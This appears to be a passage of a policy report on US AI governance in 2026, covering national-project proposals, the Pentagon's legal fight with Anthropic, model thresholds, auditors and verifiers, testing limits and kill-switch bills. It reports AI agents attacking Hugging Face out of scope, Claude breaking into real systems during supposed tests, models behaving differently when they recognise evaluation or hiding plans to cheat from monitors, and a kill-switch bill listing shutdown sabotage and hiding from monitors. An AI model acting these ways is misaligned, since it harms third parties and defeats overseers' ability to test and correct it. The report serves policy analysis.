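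DARPA would lead the research, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write the benchmarks. The NSF would fund universities, and the Energy Department would provide its supercomputers. The Federation wants Congress to commit money for several years at a time. A laboratory whose budget covers only one year can't easily hire people for a project that will take five.

The comparison with the genome somewhat overstates how long a map of an AI model would stay useful. Human DNA changes little over decades, but developers replace their models every few months, and a detailed map of one model may be little help in understanding the next. That is a reason to spend public money on methods that carry over to new models rather than on complete descriptions of old ones.

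Access is another difficulty. University researchers can examine the inner workings of models that anyone may download, but a worrying behaviour might appear first in a more capable model that a company keeps private. The Action Plan would have the government work with technology companies to give researchers access to computing power, data and models. For this access to be useful, its terms need to let researchers examine the inside of a model and publish what they find without the owner's approval.

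The Federation also suggested a non-profit foundation that could collect private money for NIST, the parent body of CAISI. Its most likely donors, however, are the companies whose models CAISI tests, which would create a conflict of interest. Direct appropriations would avoid this conflict but cost taxpayers more.

### Proposals for a national project

Grants leave the most powerful models in private hands. Several proposals would change that, to very different degrees.

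In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence. The Commission described this as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive field. Congress would let the executive branch sign large, multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The Pentagon would give the project's supplies its highest priority rating, so manufacturers would have to fill those orders before others. Neither measure concerns safety, and the Commission did not specify who would own the result.

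The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is more modest, although the order compares it to the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform and use it to train models for research in fields such as energy and materials, with companies as partners. The mission could give the government the equipment and staff for a larger project later, but its stated purpose is to speed up research, and it does not put the government in charge of the frontier companies.

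Another group of proposals would create an international AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre near Geneva. CERN's member states fund it jointly and govern it through a council, and its founding treaty rules out military work. In the mild version, the laboratory would do safety research that no country wants to fund alone. In the strict version, it would be the only place in the world allowed to train the most advanced models. The strict version would need every major power to agree, and it could not follow CERN's practice of publishing its results, since anyone could copy and misuse a published model.

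Nationalisation can also be partial, and ownership and control do not always go together. In 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel but no seat on its board. The same year it obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets the president veto certain decisions but does not give the government an owner's share of the profits. A golden share in an AI company could provide a veto over the release of a model, the sale of the company or the removal of safeguards.

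Full nationalisation would transfer the models, the computers and probably the staff to the state. A president would need Congress to authorise this. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills because Congress had not authorised it. The Constitution would also require the government to compensate the owners fairly, and the government could not compel researchers to stay.

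| Proposal | Who would own the model | Who would command it | What would limit misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan-style programme | Undecided; it would depend on the contracts | The executive branch, through contracts | Contract terms and Congress's control of the budget |
| Genesis Mission | The government or its partners, depending on their agreements | The Energy Department, under White House direction | Vetting of users, security rules and existing law |
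| CERN-style laboratory | The member states jointly | A council of those states | Treaty terms, and the need for several governments to agree |
| Partial nationalisation | Private shareholders, perhaps alongside the state | Company managers, subject to government vetoes | Courts, and managers who can refuse |
| Full nationalisation | The federal government | The president, through an agency | Congress, courts, and whatever limits the founding law contained |

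All these plans are weakest in the last column. Most of their supporters have thought harder about how to build the model than about how to stop the people in charge from abusing it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the government fought Anthropic, one of its suppliers, over who decides what a model may do. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts both sides accept. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a special version, Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms allowed Claude Gov to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

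Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem at the time. While they were in force, it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. It believed that Claude was not reliable enough for weapons decisions in which a mistake could kill the wrong people. It also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was never written to address. Better testing might settle the technical claim about weapons, but the claim about surveillance is political, because Anthropic was refusing to help with something that Congress had not prohibited.

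Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February 2026 and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If they did not agree, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label that bars a supplier from defence work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

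Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth prohibited military contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business. The Pentagon still expected Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

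Hegseth had acted under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It won in California on 27 August. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude through a back door after delivery, and argued mainly that it did not trust the company. Judge Rita Lin ruled that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them, denied it a proper chance to respond, and exceeded the law they relied on. She also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

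On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way, two to one, on the separate designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable. The government had evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms. The majority accepted that a refusal during combat could lead to deaths, and held that a supplier can be a risk without meaning harm. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that this law too required malicious intent.

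The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin found that it was retaliating for Anthropic's public criticism. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court saw "no causal connection" between the criticism and the designation, which it attributed to the failed contract talks. Lin's reading seems more convincing for the wider ban, because the failed talks explain why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why a contractor should be unable to use Claude for work unrelated to the military.

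The dispute is not quite over. The Pentagon told the trade publication MeriTalk that it had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*), while the California ruling against the broader restrictions remains in place. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

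The Pentagon's side has a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, wrote for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but they can't remove Anthropic's chief executive. This is a strong reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a much weaker one for the label, which also keeps Claude out of other companies' defence work.

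The appeals court's interpretation could affect far more than this company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud provider that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills would now be a supply chain risk. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* makes a similar point, that a power traditionally used against hostile or compromised suppliers may now apply to American companies whose terms interfere with operations. If the ruling stands, the government will have considerable control over AI companies that depend on defence contracts, without having to buy shares in them.

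Anthropic's refusal made the two uses a public issue and gave judges something to review, but it did not prevent either use. Hegseth told the company in February that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns. Private ownership restrains the government only if enough capable companies refuse the same uses.

### One project or several

Supporters of a single public project believe that, without domestic rivals, it would be free of the commercial pressure to cut tests short. Suppose, for illustration, that four companies each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 18.5%. A single project would be safer overall even if its chance of causing a disaster were 15%, three times that of any one company.

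The example overstates the advantage of a single project in two ways. Companies that use similar methods will have similar blind spots, so their failures would tend to coincide, and the combined risk would be lower than 18.5%. And the number of racers falls only if the government closes or absorbs the existing companies. The Commission's programme would pay them to go faster, and Genesis leaves them in business, so neither would produce the safety benefit of having fewer racers. Full nationalisation or the strict version of the international laboratory might, but these are the hardest proposals to pass.

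Security is a stronger argument for a public project than the Hugging Face attack may make it seem. Intelligence agencies have far more experience than software companies in vetting staff and protecting secrets from foreign spies. One site is also easier to guard than several, though it gives spies a single target. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the original Manhattan Project's Los Alamos laboratory, passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. A guarded building would not have stopped the July attack, which came from the inside, and officials under pressure to win a race could misjudge a sandbox as OpenAI's staff did.

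The argument against a single project is that it could weaken a check on rulers, who have always needed other people's help. A government that wants to spy on its opponents or arrest them needs analysts, police officers and soldiers, and some of them will refuse or talk to a journalist. Sufficiently capable AI could do much of this work without objecting, so whoever controlled the only such system would need far fewer willing people. In a January 2026 essay that became part of the court record, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for firm limits to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism", including in democracies.

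Successful alignment would make this danger worse if it meant only obedience. A friendly model would also refuse to help its government harm people. McGinnis was not very worried about this, as he thought the United States could be trusted with military AI more than most countries and would have strong incentives to restrain systems that might escape human control. He may be right about escape, since militaries don't want weapons that ignore orders. But the Anthropic dispute was about orders the AI would follow, and the supplier, rather than the government, wanted the limits.

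A few private companies also concentrate power, and their executives answer to shareholders rather than voters. But a company has no army or police force, and a government it does not control can sue it or break it up. Full nationalisation would remove that check by combining the strongest AI with the power to arrest people, which makes it the riskiest of the proposals, at least until someone designs better safeguards.

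A declared national project could also intensify the race abroad. A rival government that sees the United States racing for a decisive military advantage has a strong reason to start its own project or steal the results. Such projects are also difficult to stop. The Manhattan Project began out of fear that Germany would build the bomb first, but it continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. A slogan about racing makes it harder to agree on limits later, even though China is already investing heavily in AI and may not need provoking.

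Some safeguards could reduce the risks of a public project. The founding law could prohibit particular uses, such as tracking Americans without a warrant, instead of permitting everything that is lawful. It could require two agencies to approve any change to the model's restrictions, and require every use to be recorded in a log that congressional investigators can read and officials can't edit. Developers could also train the model to refuse certain orders from anyone, including the president. The Pentagon would probably object to that training for the same reason it objected to Anthropic's terms.

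The atomic bomb is a partial precedent. In 1946, more than a year after the first test, Congress voted to transfer nuclear weapons development from the Army to a civilian commission. An AI project would need to settle who would control its model before the model worked, because the people in command of a working model might be able to refuse to hand it over.

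## Which AI systems the rules would cover, and who would test them

The main AI bills would have outside testers examine the most advanced models, so they have to define which models qualify. If Congress sets the threshold too low, start-ups will pay for audits of harmless products, and if it sets the threshold too high, a dangerous model could reach the public untested. Most proposals base the threshold on computing power, money or both. The June executive order instead covers models that are good enough at hacking. Hacking ability is closer to what people fear, but officials have to test a model to learn whether the order covers it.

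### Computing power

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Trahan has since revised the bill, so some details of the July text may not survive.

Developers can estimate training compute with a common rule of thumb:

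compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
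|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

These are roughly the sizes of two Llama models that Meta released in 2024. Meta would have had to train the larger one on about 42 trillion tokens to reach FRONTIER's threshold.

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer knows roughly where a model will fall relative to it, and so which rules will apply, before training starts. Nobody can learn this so early by testing a model's abilities. A regulator can also check the compute figure against the number of chips used and how long they ran.

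But better training methods let developers get the same ability from less compute, so models with dangerous abilities gradually fall below any fixed compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year (an invented rate), a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, an eighth as much. FRONTIER would direct officials to consider such gains when they review the threshold, at least every two years, but they could only raise it. That would help if ordinary models grew past the threshold, but officials who found a dangerous model below it would have to ask Congress to change the law.

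The threshold also omits the computing a model uses to answer questions, although FRONTIER does count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are further rounds of training. A developer can therefore get better results by letting a model reason for an hour instead of a minute, or by having it try a problem a hundred times and keeping the best attempt, without raising the official figure. A single model's training figure also would not reflect what a group of agents can do when they share what they learn, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

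Another gap comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on a large one's answers. The small model can gain much of the large one's skill with a fraction of the compute. FRONTIER counts modifications to an existing model, but a new model trained on another's answers is arguably not a modification.

### Money

Spending and revenue tests are meant to spare small companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored FRONTIER in July, wanted it to cover "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July version has three tiers, and a company in a higher tier also has the duties of those below it. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets them out:

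| Tier | Who is in it | Main duty related to testing |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, including any risk assessments |
| Large | Also has revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Hire an auditor every year to check that it follows its own safety framework |
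| Very large | Also has revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Hire a licensed verifier to assess whether the framework is good enough |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post about the bill, puts roughly five companies in the top tier.

Because a developer must meet both the spending and the revenue thresholds to leave the lowest tier, a laboratory that spent $20 billion on research and sold nothing would stay there. This could happen, since Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, said its first product would be superintelligence itself. A test that required, for example, over $100 million in training costs and $500 million in revenue would also exclude such a laboratory.

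Anthropic's proposal avoids this. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would cover a company training very large models if the company had AI revenue above $500 million a year or AI research costs above $1 billion a year, so a laboratory with no customers could qualify through its spending.

FRONTIER's sponsors narrowed its coverage between June and July. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the June draft, part of a longer bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, defined large developers as those with over $500 million in annual revenue. All of them would have needed a licensed verifier. By July, only developers in the very large tier would have needed one. A company with $1 billion in annual revenue would have been covered by the June requirement but not the July one, because its three-year total of $3 billion would fall below that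 tier's threshold.

Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford an audit, but a poor one to whether its model can help someone make a weapon. A better rule would use revenue to decide which companies do the routine paperwork, and let the regulator also cover any model with alarming test results, whatever its developer earned.

### From access to result

The bills propose three main ways to test AI systems. SAFE AI would put government evaluators inside the companies. FRONTIER and MONITOR, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would rely on independent verification organisations. These are private bodies that the government recognises to test or audit developers. The American AI Security Act would send models to the NSA.

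| | SAFE AI | FRONTIER, July text | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the company | A licensed private verifier, which the company hires | The NSA |
| When | Before internal or outside deployment | Continuously, with a report at least every six months | Before release, for 30 days plus a possible 30 more |
| What they look for | Whether the model meets government safety standards | Whether the company's safeguards against catastrophe are adequate | Help with serious cyberattacks, or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons |
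| Who gets the result | The government | The government and the company at the same moment | The government, which sends recommendations to the company |

**Access.** Under the American AI Security Act, developers would give the NSA their models and information about training, safety tests and deployment plans, MeriTalk reports. FRONTIER's verifiers could ask for any records, systems and staff they reasonably needed, without redactions. Companies could impose security rules to protect their secrets, but verifiers would have to describe in their reports any restriction that materially limited their work.

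Industry critics of the June draft argued that audits and data-sharing could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. They have a point, because each outsider with access is another person a spy could bribe or hack. FRONTIER would let companies restrict the yearly compliance auditors' note-taking and require them to read documents on the premises. This would protect the secrets fairly well, but it would also slow the auditors down.

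A test just before release would not have covered the model behind most of the agents in the July attack, because OpenAI never meant to release it. SAFE AI's evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally, and FRONTIER's verifiers would also have to assess risks from internal use. Even these checks might have come too late to prevent the July attack, because it took place during a test. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Amodei's proposal at the end of November called for risk assessments before companies train advanced models, as well as before they use them internally.

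FRONTIER defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to contribute materially, by giving someone help with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. The definition covers both misuse by people and misbehaviour by the model. The NSA's review would instead focus on capabilities that help attackers, so, like the June order, it could miss a model with harmful aims but modest capabilities.

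A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, named more of these behaviours. Under the text on congress.wiki, a federal testing programme would have reported on whether models could copy themselves, scheme or automate AI development. Trahan's revision of FRONTIER would move in this direction by adding disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

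To decide whether a model passes, FRONTIER's verifiers would ask whether the company has reduced the risks enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh them. This test could allow a very dangerous model. For example, a hypothetical model with $100 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass, because its expected damage is only $10 billion. The benefits would also be much easier to estimate than the chance of disaster, since a company has sales forecasts but no record of past catastrophes. Under SAFE AI, the government would set safety standards that models must meet, which gives testers a clearer job as long as officials can write good standards.

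FRONTIER would go further than the Accord's audits by dividing the work in two, as the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, explains. An auditor would check whether the company follows its safety framework, and the verifier would separately assess whether the framework would be adequate if followed. A company that fully followed a weak framework could then pass the audit but fail the assessment.

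The company would publish a redacted copy of the yearly audit within 30 days. The verifier would send its own report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company could not bargain over the findings before officials saw them. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could then consider an emergency order. Anthropic's draft bill sets the same limit for outside evaluators registered with the department.

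For lesser problems the verifier could only recommend changes. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the verifier model and is its main promoter, welcomed FRONTIER but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is close.

### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators embedded in a company have the best chance of catching a problem that develops slowly. In May, two months before the attack, OpenAI's agents were leaving notes for one another. An evaluator working at the company might have asked about the notes and reported the answers to someone outside.

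The idea has support from companies as well as their critics. Common Dreams quotes Amodei's call for independent evaluators with "employee-like access". In September 2026, Schiff praised the suggestion of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and argued that the law should require them at all of them, not only those that volunteer (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). SAFE AI would go further by making the evaluators government staff. Its Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, describes the bill more modestly as "an outside set of eyes" on companies' work (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

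The government already stations inspectors inside companies in other industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has them at nuclear power plants, and bank regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks. But after the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision, and he found that examiners had often deferred to the banks they were supposed to watch. Inspectors who work alongside a company's staff come to share their assumptions, and some hope for a job there later. Regulators can reduce these problems by moving inspectors between sites and restricting which jobs they may take afterwards.

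Embedded evaluators might also make the same mistakes as the people around them. When OpenAI's staff let the test run continue after the June alert, an outside evaluator might have been more suspicious, or might have trusted the sandbox as they did. Evaluators therefore need the power to report concerns to their own superiors without the company's consent.

### When the developer pays the auditor

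Under FRONTIER, each developer would choose and pay its own auditor and verifier. An auditor that reports problems may lose the client, so it has a reason to be lenient even without being asked. Supporters of private verifiers argue that they can adapt faster than a federal regulator, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) called them "inherently more agile" in June. Fathom likewise wants verifiers to compete by improving their methods. But verifiers could also compete by being lenient, and a company choosing its own verifier may prefer that.

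Credit rating agencies show the danger of letting companies choose and pay their own evaluators. Bond issuers paid the agencies to rate their bonds and could switch agencies if they disliked the grade. The government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated triple-A in 2006. Payment was one cause, and another was that the agencies' models underestimated how far house prices could fall. AI verifiers would have both problems, the second because their methods are newer than the agencies' were.

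Better evidence that payment itself matters comes from an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo and three other economists published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just under the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories began to pollute less. Judging an AI company's safeguards is much harder than measuring smoke, so a mistaken AI audit would be harder to catch and the auditor's incentives matter more.

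Under FRONTIER, a company and its compliance auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment could not depend on the audit's result. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on verifiers' independence.

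These rules resemble the ones Congress adopted for financial auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling many of those other services to the companies they audit, and created a public board to inspect auditors' work. This reduced the conflict of interest but did not eliminate it, because clients still pay their auditors.

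Another problem is that AI verifiers would have very few potential clients. If only five companies need a verifier, a verifier with two of them as clients could lose half its income by offending one. A ban on success fees would not fix that. Congress could have the Commerce Department assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers, as in the Gujarat experiment. Under the July text, large developers would already pay a fee to cover the cost of their registration, so a levy would not be completely new.

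Making verifiers liable for careless reports is another possible remedy, because it would give them a financial reason to be careful. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the June draft would have given verifiers a liability shield. Some protection is arguably justified, since a small testing group could not survive a lawsuit over a billion-dollar accident and might never enter the market. But a shield that covered carelessness would remove one of the few pressures on verifiers that do not depend on keeping their clients happy.

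Government testing avoids the conflict of interest that arises when developers pay their testers. But officials may not be neutral either, since they may want a model released quickly to keep ahead of China, or want to use it themselves. Gottheimer complains that outside testers lack capacity, but the government may lack it too.

### What a test can establish

A test can prove that a model is dangerous much more easily than it can prove that it is safe. If testers get a model to write working attack software, they know that it can. If they fail, the model may be unable to do it, or the testers may not have found the right instructions or given it enough time.

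Rare behaviour is especially hard to find in testing. In the runs that Anthropic identified as possibly having reached the internet, Claude broke into real systems about once in every 23,500. If each run were independent, a test of 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of catching at least one break-in, and testers would need roughly 70,000 runs for a 95% chance. A model that breaks into systems this rarely would probably pass a modest safety test, and it might then run millions of times after release.

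The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. By 2025 researchers had good evidence that leading models could often tell tests from ordinary use. That year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found that models took fewer hidden actions against their instructions when they recognised a test. A model can therefore pass because it has good aims or because it recognised the test. Testers try to make their tests more realistic, but models also get better at noticing small signs that a situation is artificial.

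Mistaking a real situation for a test is also dangerous, as Claude's attacks on real companies during supposed simulations showed. If models learn that strange situations are usually tests, they may treat a real emergency as a test.

Testers can sometimes detect such beliefs by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. This was how investigators learned that many of the July agents knew the attack was out of scope. But the written reasoning may not show everything that affects an answer. In 2025 OpenAI researchers found that when they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it sometimes kept cheating but stopped mentioning the plan. In July 2025 researchers from several laboratories warned that developers could lose the ability to monitor models this way altogether. Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, recently told the Associated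 Press that it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing". Purser's institute still wants compulsory audits for every frontier developer.

Testing is still worth requiring because it catches some dangerous abilities. Its limits favour some testing arrangements over others, however. A 30-day review is best suited to measuring what a model can do, such as how well it attacks a computer network, but is much worse at showing how the model behaves when there are no signs of a test. Evaluators who stay inside a company can follow the model's ordinary work for months, when there are fewer such signs.

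The limits are a more serious problem for FRONTIER. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's policy proposals, warns that evaluations of severe risks and outside audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. Yet the Commerce Department could license a verifier only after finding every part of the verifier's plan adequate to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The largest companies' duty to hire a verifier would begin one year after the department licensed the first one able to take on the work. An official who applied the licensing standard strictly might license nobody, in which case the duty would never begin. If the official were more lenient, the system would start on time, but verifiers would be certifying safeguards they do not yet know how to judge.

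## Permission to release a model, and orders to stop one

A worrying test result helps protect people only if someone can act on it. Officials could get that power through licensing, which bars a developer from releasing a model until an authority approves it. Alternatively, developers could release models without approval, but officials could issue halting orders, which require a company to stop releasing, running or training a particular model.

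The choice between requiring a licence and relying on orders to halt a model matters most when officials do nothing. If a licensing agency is short of staff or can't decide, the model stays unreleased, but if an agency that can only halt models is equally slow, the model is released and stays in use. A developer that needs a licence must show that its model is safe enough before releasing it, whereas officials who want to halt a model must first notice the danger and then show that it is real.

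The importance of the burden of proof depends on how much proof the law demands. Suppose a licence requires 99% confidence that a model is safe, while a halting order requires officials to show that it is more likely dangerous than not. If testers estimate the chance that a model is dangerous at 20%, or anywhere else between 1% and 50%, the licensing agency must refuse it, but the agency with a halting power can't stop it. Many real models could fall in that range, because testers "still can't say when we've tested enough to call a system safe", according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

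Some laws mix the two systems. The American AI Security Act would require a review before release, but let the company go ahead if officials missed their deadline. American drug law once worked similarly. Under a 1938 act, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. An overworked reviewer who missed the deadline could have let the drug onto the market. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects, and Congress ended automatic approval the following year.

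### How officials stopped a model in June 2026

The government has already stopped a model without a licensing law or clear legal authority to halt one. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said that officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find and exploit software flaws. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

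*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes objections from members of both parties, who wanted to know the legal basis for the controls, and a lawsuit from Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm. The department withdrew the controls at the end of the month but said it "reserves the right to reevaluate". That month the administration also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners.

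Export controls therefore worked quickly, but mostly because Anthropic couldn't tell Americans from foreigners. A company that could might have obeyed the same order and kept serving users in the United States, including criminals. The bills now before Congress would give officials a more reliable power, and most would also make it clearer to companies when officials might use it.

### Five ways to write the power into law

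| Proposal | Who must act first | What they must show | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The developer, by seeking approval | That the model qualifies for approval | The model stays unreleased |
| SAFE AI Act | The developer, by meeting federal standards; the Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | That the model meets the standards; or, for an emergency order, that it is dangerous | No emergency order stops the model, though the standards still bind the developer |
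| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | That a listed kind of incident has already happened | The model keeps running |
| National AI Charter framework | The company, by seeking a charter and then approval for each high-risk system | That the system is safe | The company can't operate, or the system stays unreleased |
| Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Department, by going to court | That the model poses a large, near-term risk | The model keeps running |

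Senator Schiff's MONITOR bill, the plainest licensing proposal, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues do not mention a deadline for the decision, but a law with a 30-day limit would be very different from one with no limit.

The sponsors released a discussion draft of the **SAFE AI** bill on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require models to meet federal safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Secretary could also issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as the bill became law, long before most of its other provisions took effect. In a statement from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs describes this as a targeted power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The bill would also provide for civil penalties and due process, according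 to the statement.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants a similar combination. Its *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) would let the government step in when "an imminent threat outruns the standards in force", and a court would promptly review the decision. This improves on standards alone, because officials will not have written one for every danger before it appears.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July. The bill would first place a permanent duty on companies to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off all its users or only the suspicious ones, and shut it down completely. In setting the rules, Homeland Security would have to consider milder steps too, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability or moving customers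 to an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, as it might if a hospital system depended on the model.

The department could issue an order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. The bill lists four kinds:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
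- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users and confirm that it had complied, and the department would check. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would be treated as denied. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue.

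A company that broke the bill's rules would face a fine of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The smallest company the bill covers earns $500 million a year from its model, or about $1.4 million a day, so it could not afford to defy an order for long. But a company earning $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, might prefer to pay. The more serious threat to a large developer is probably that the department could also refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to force the company to comply.

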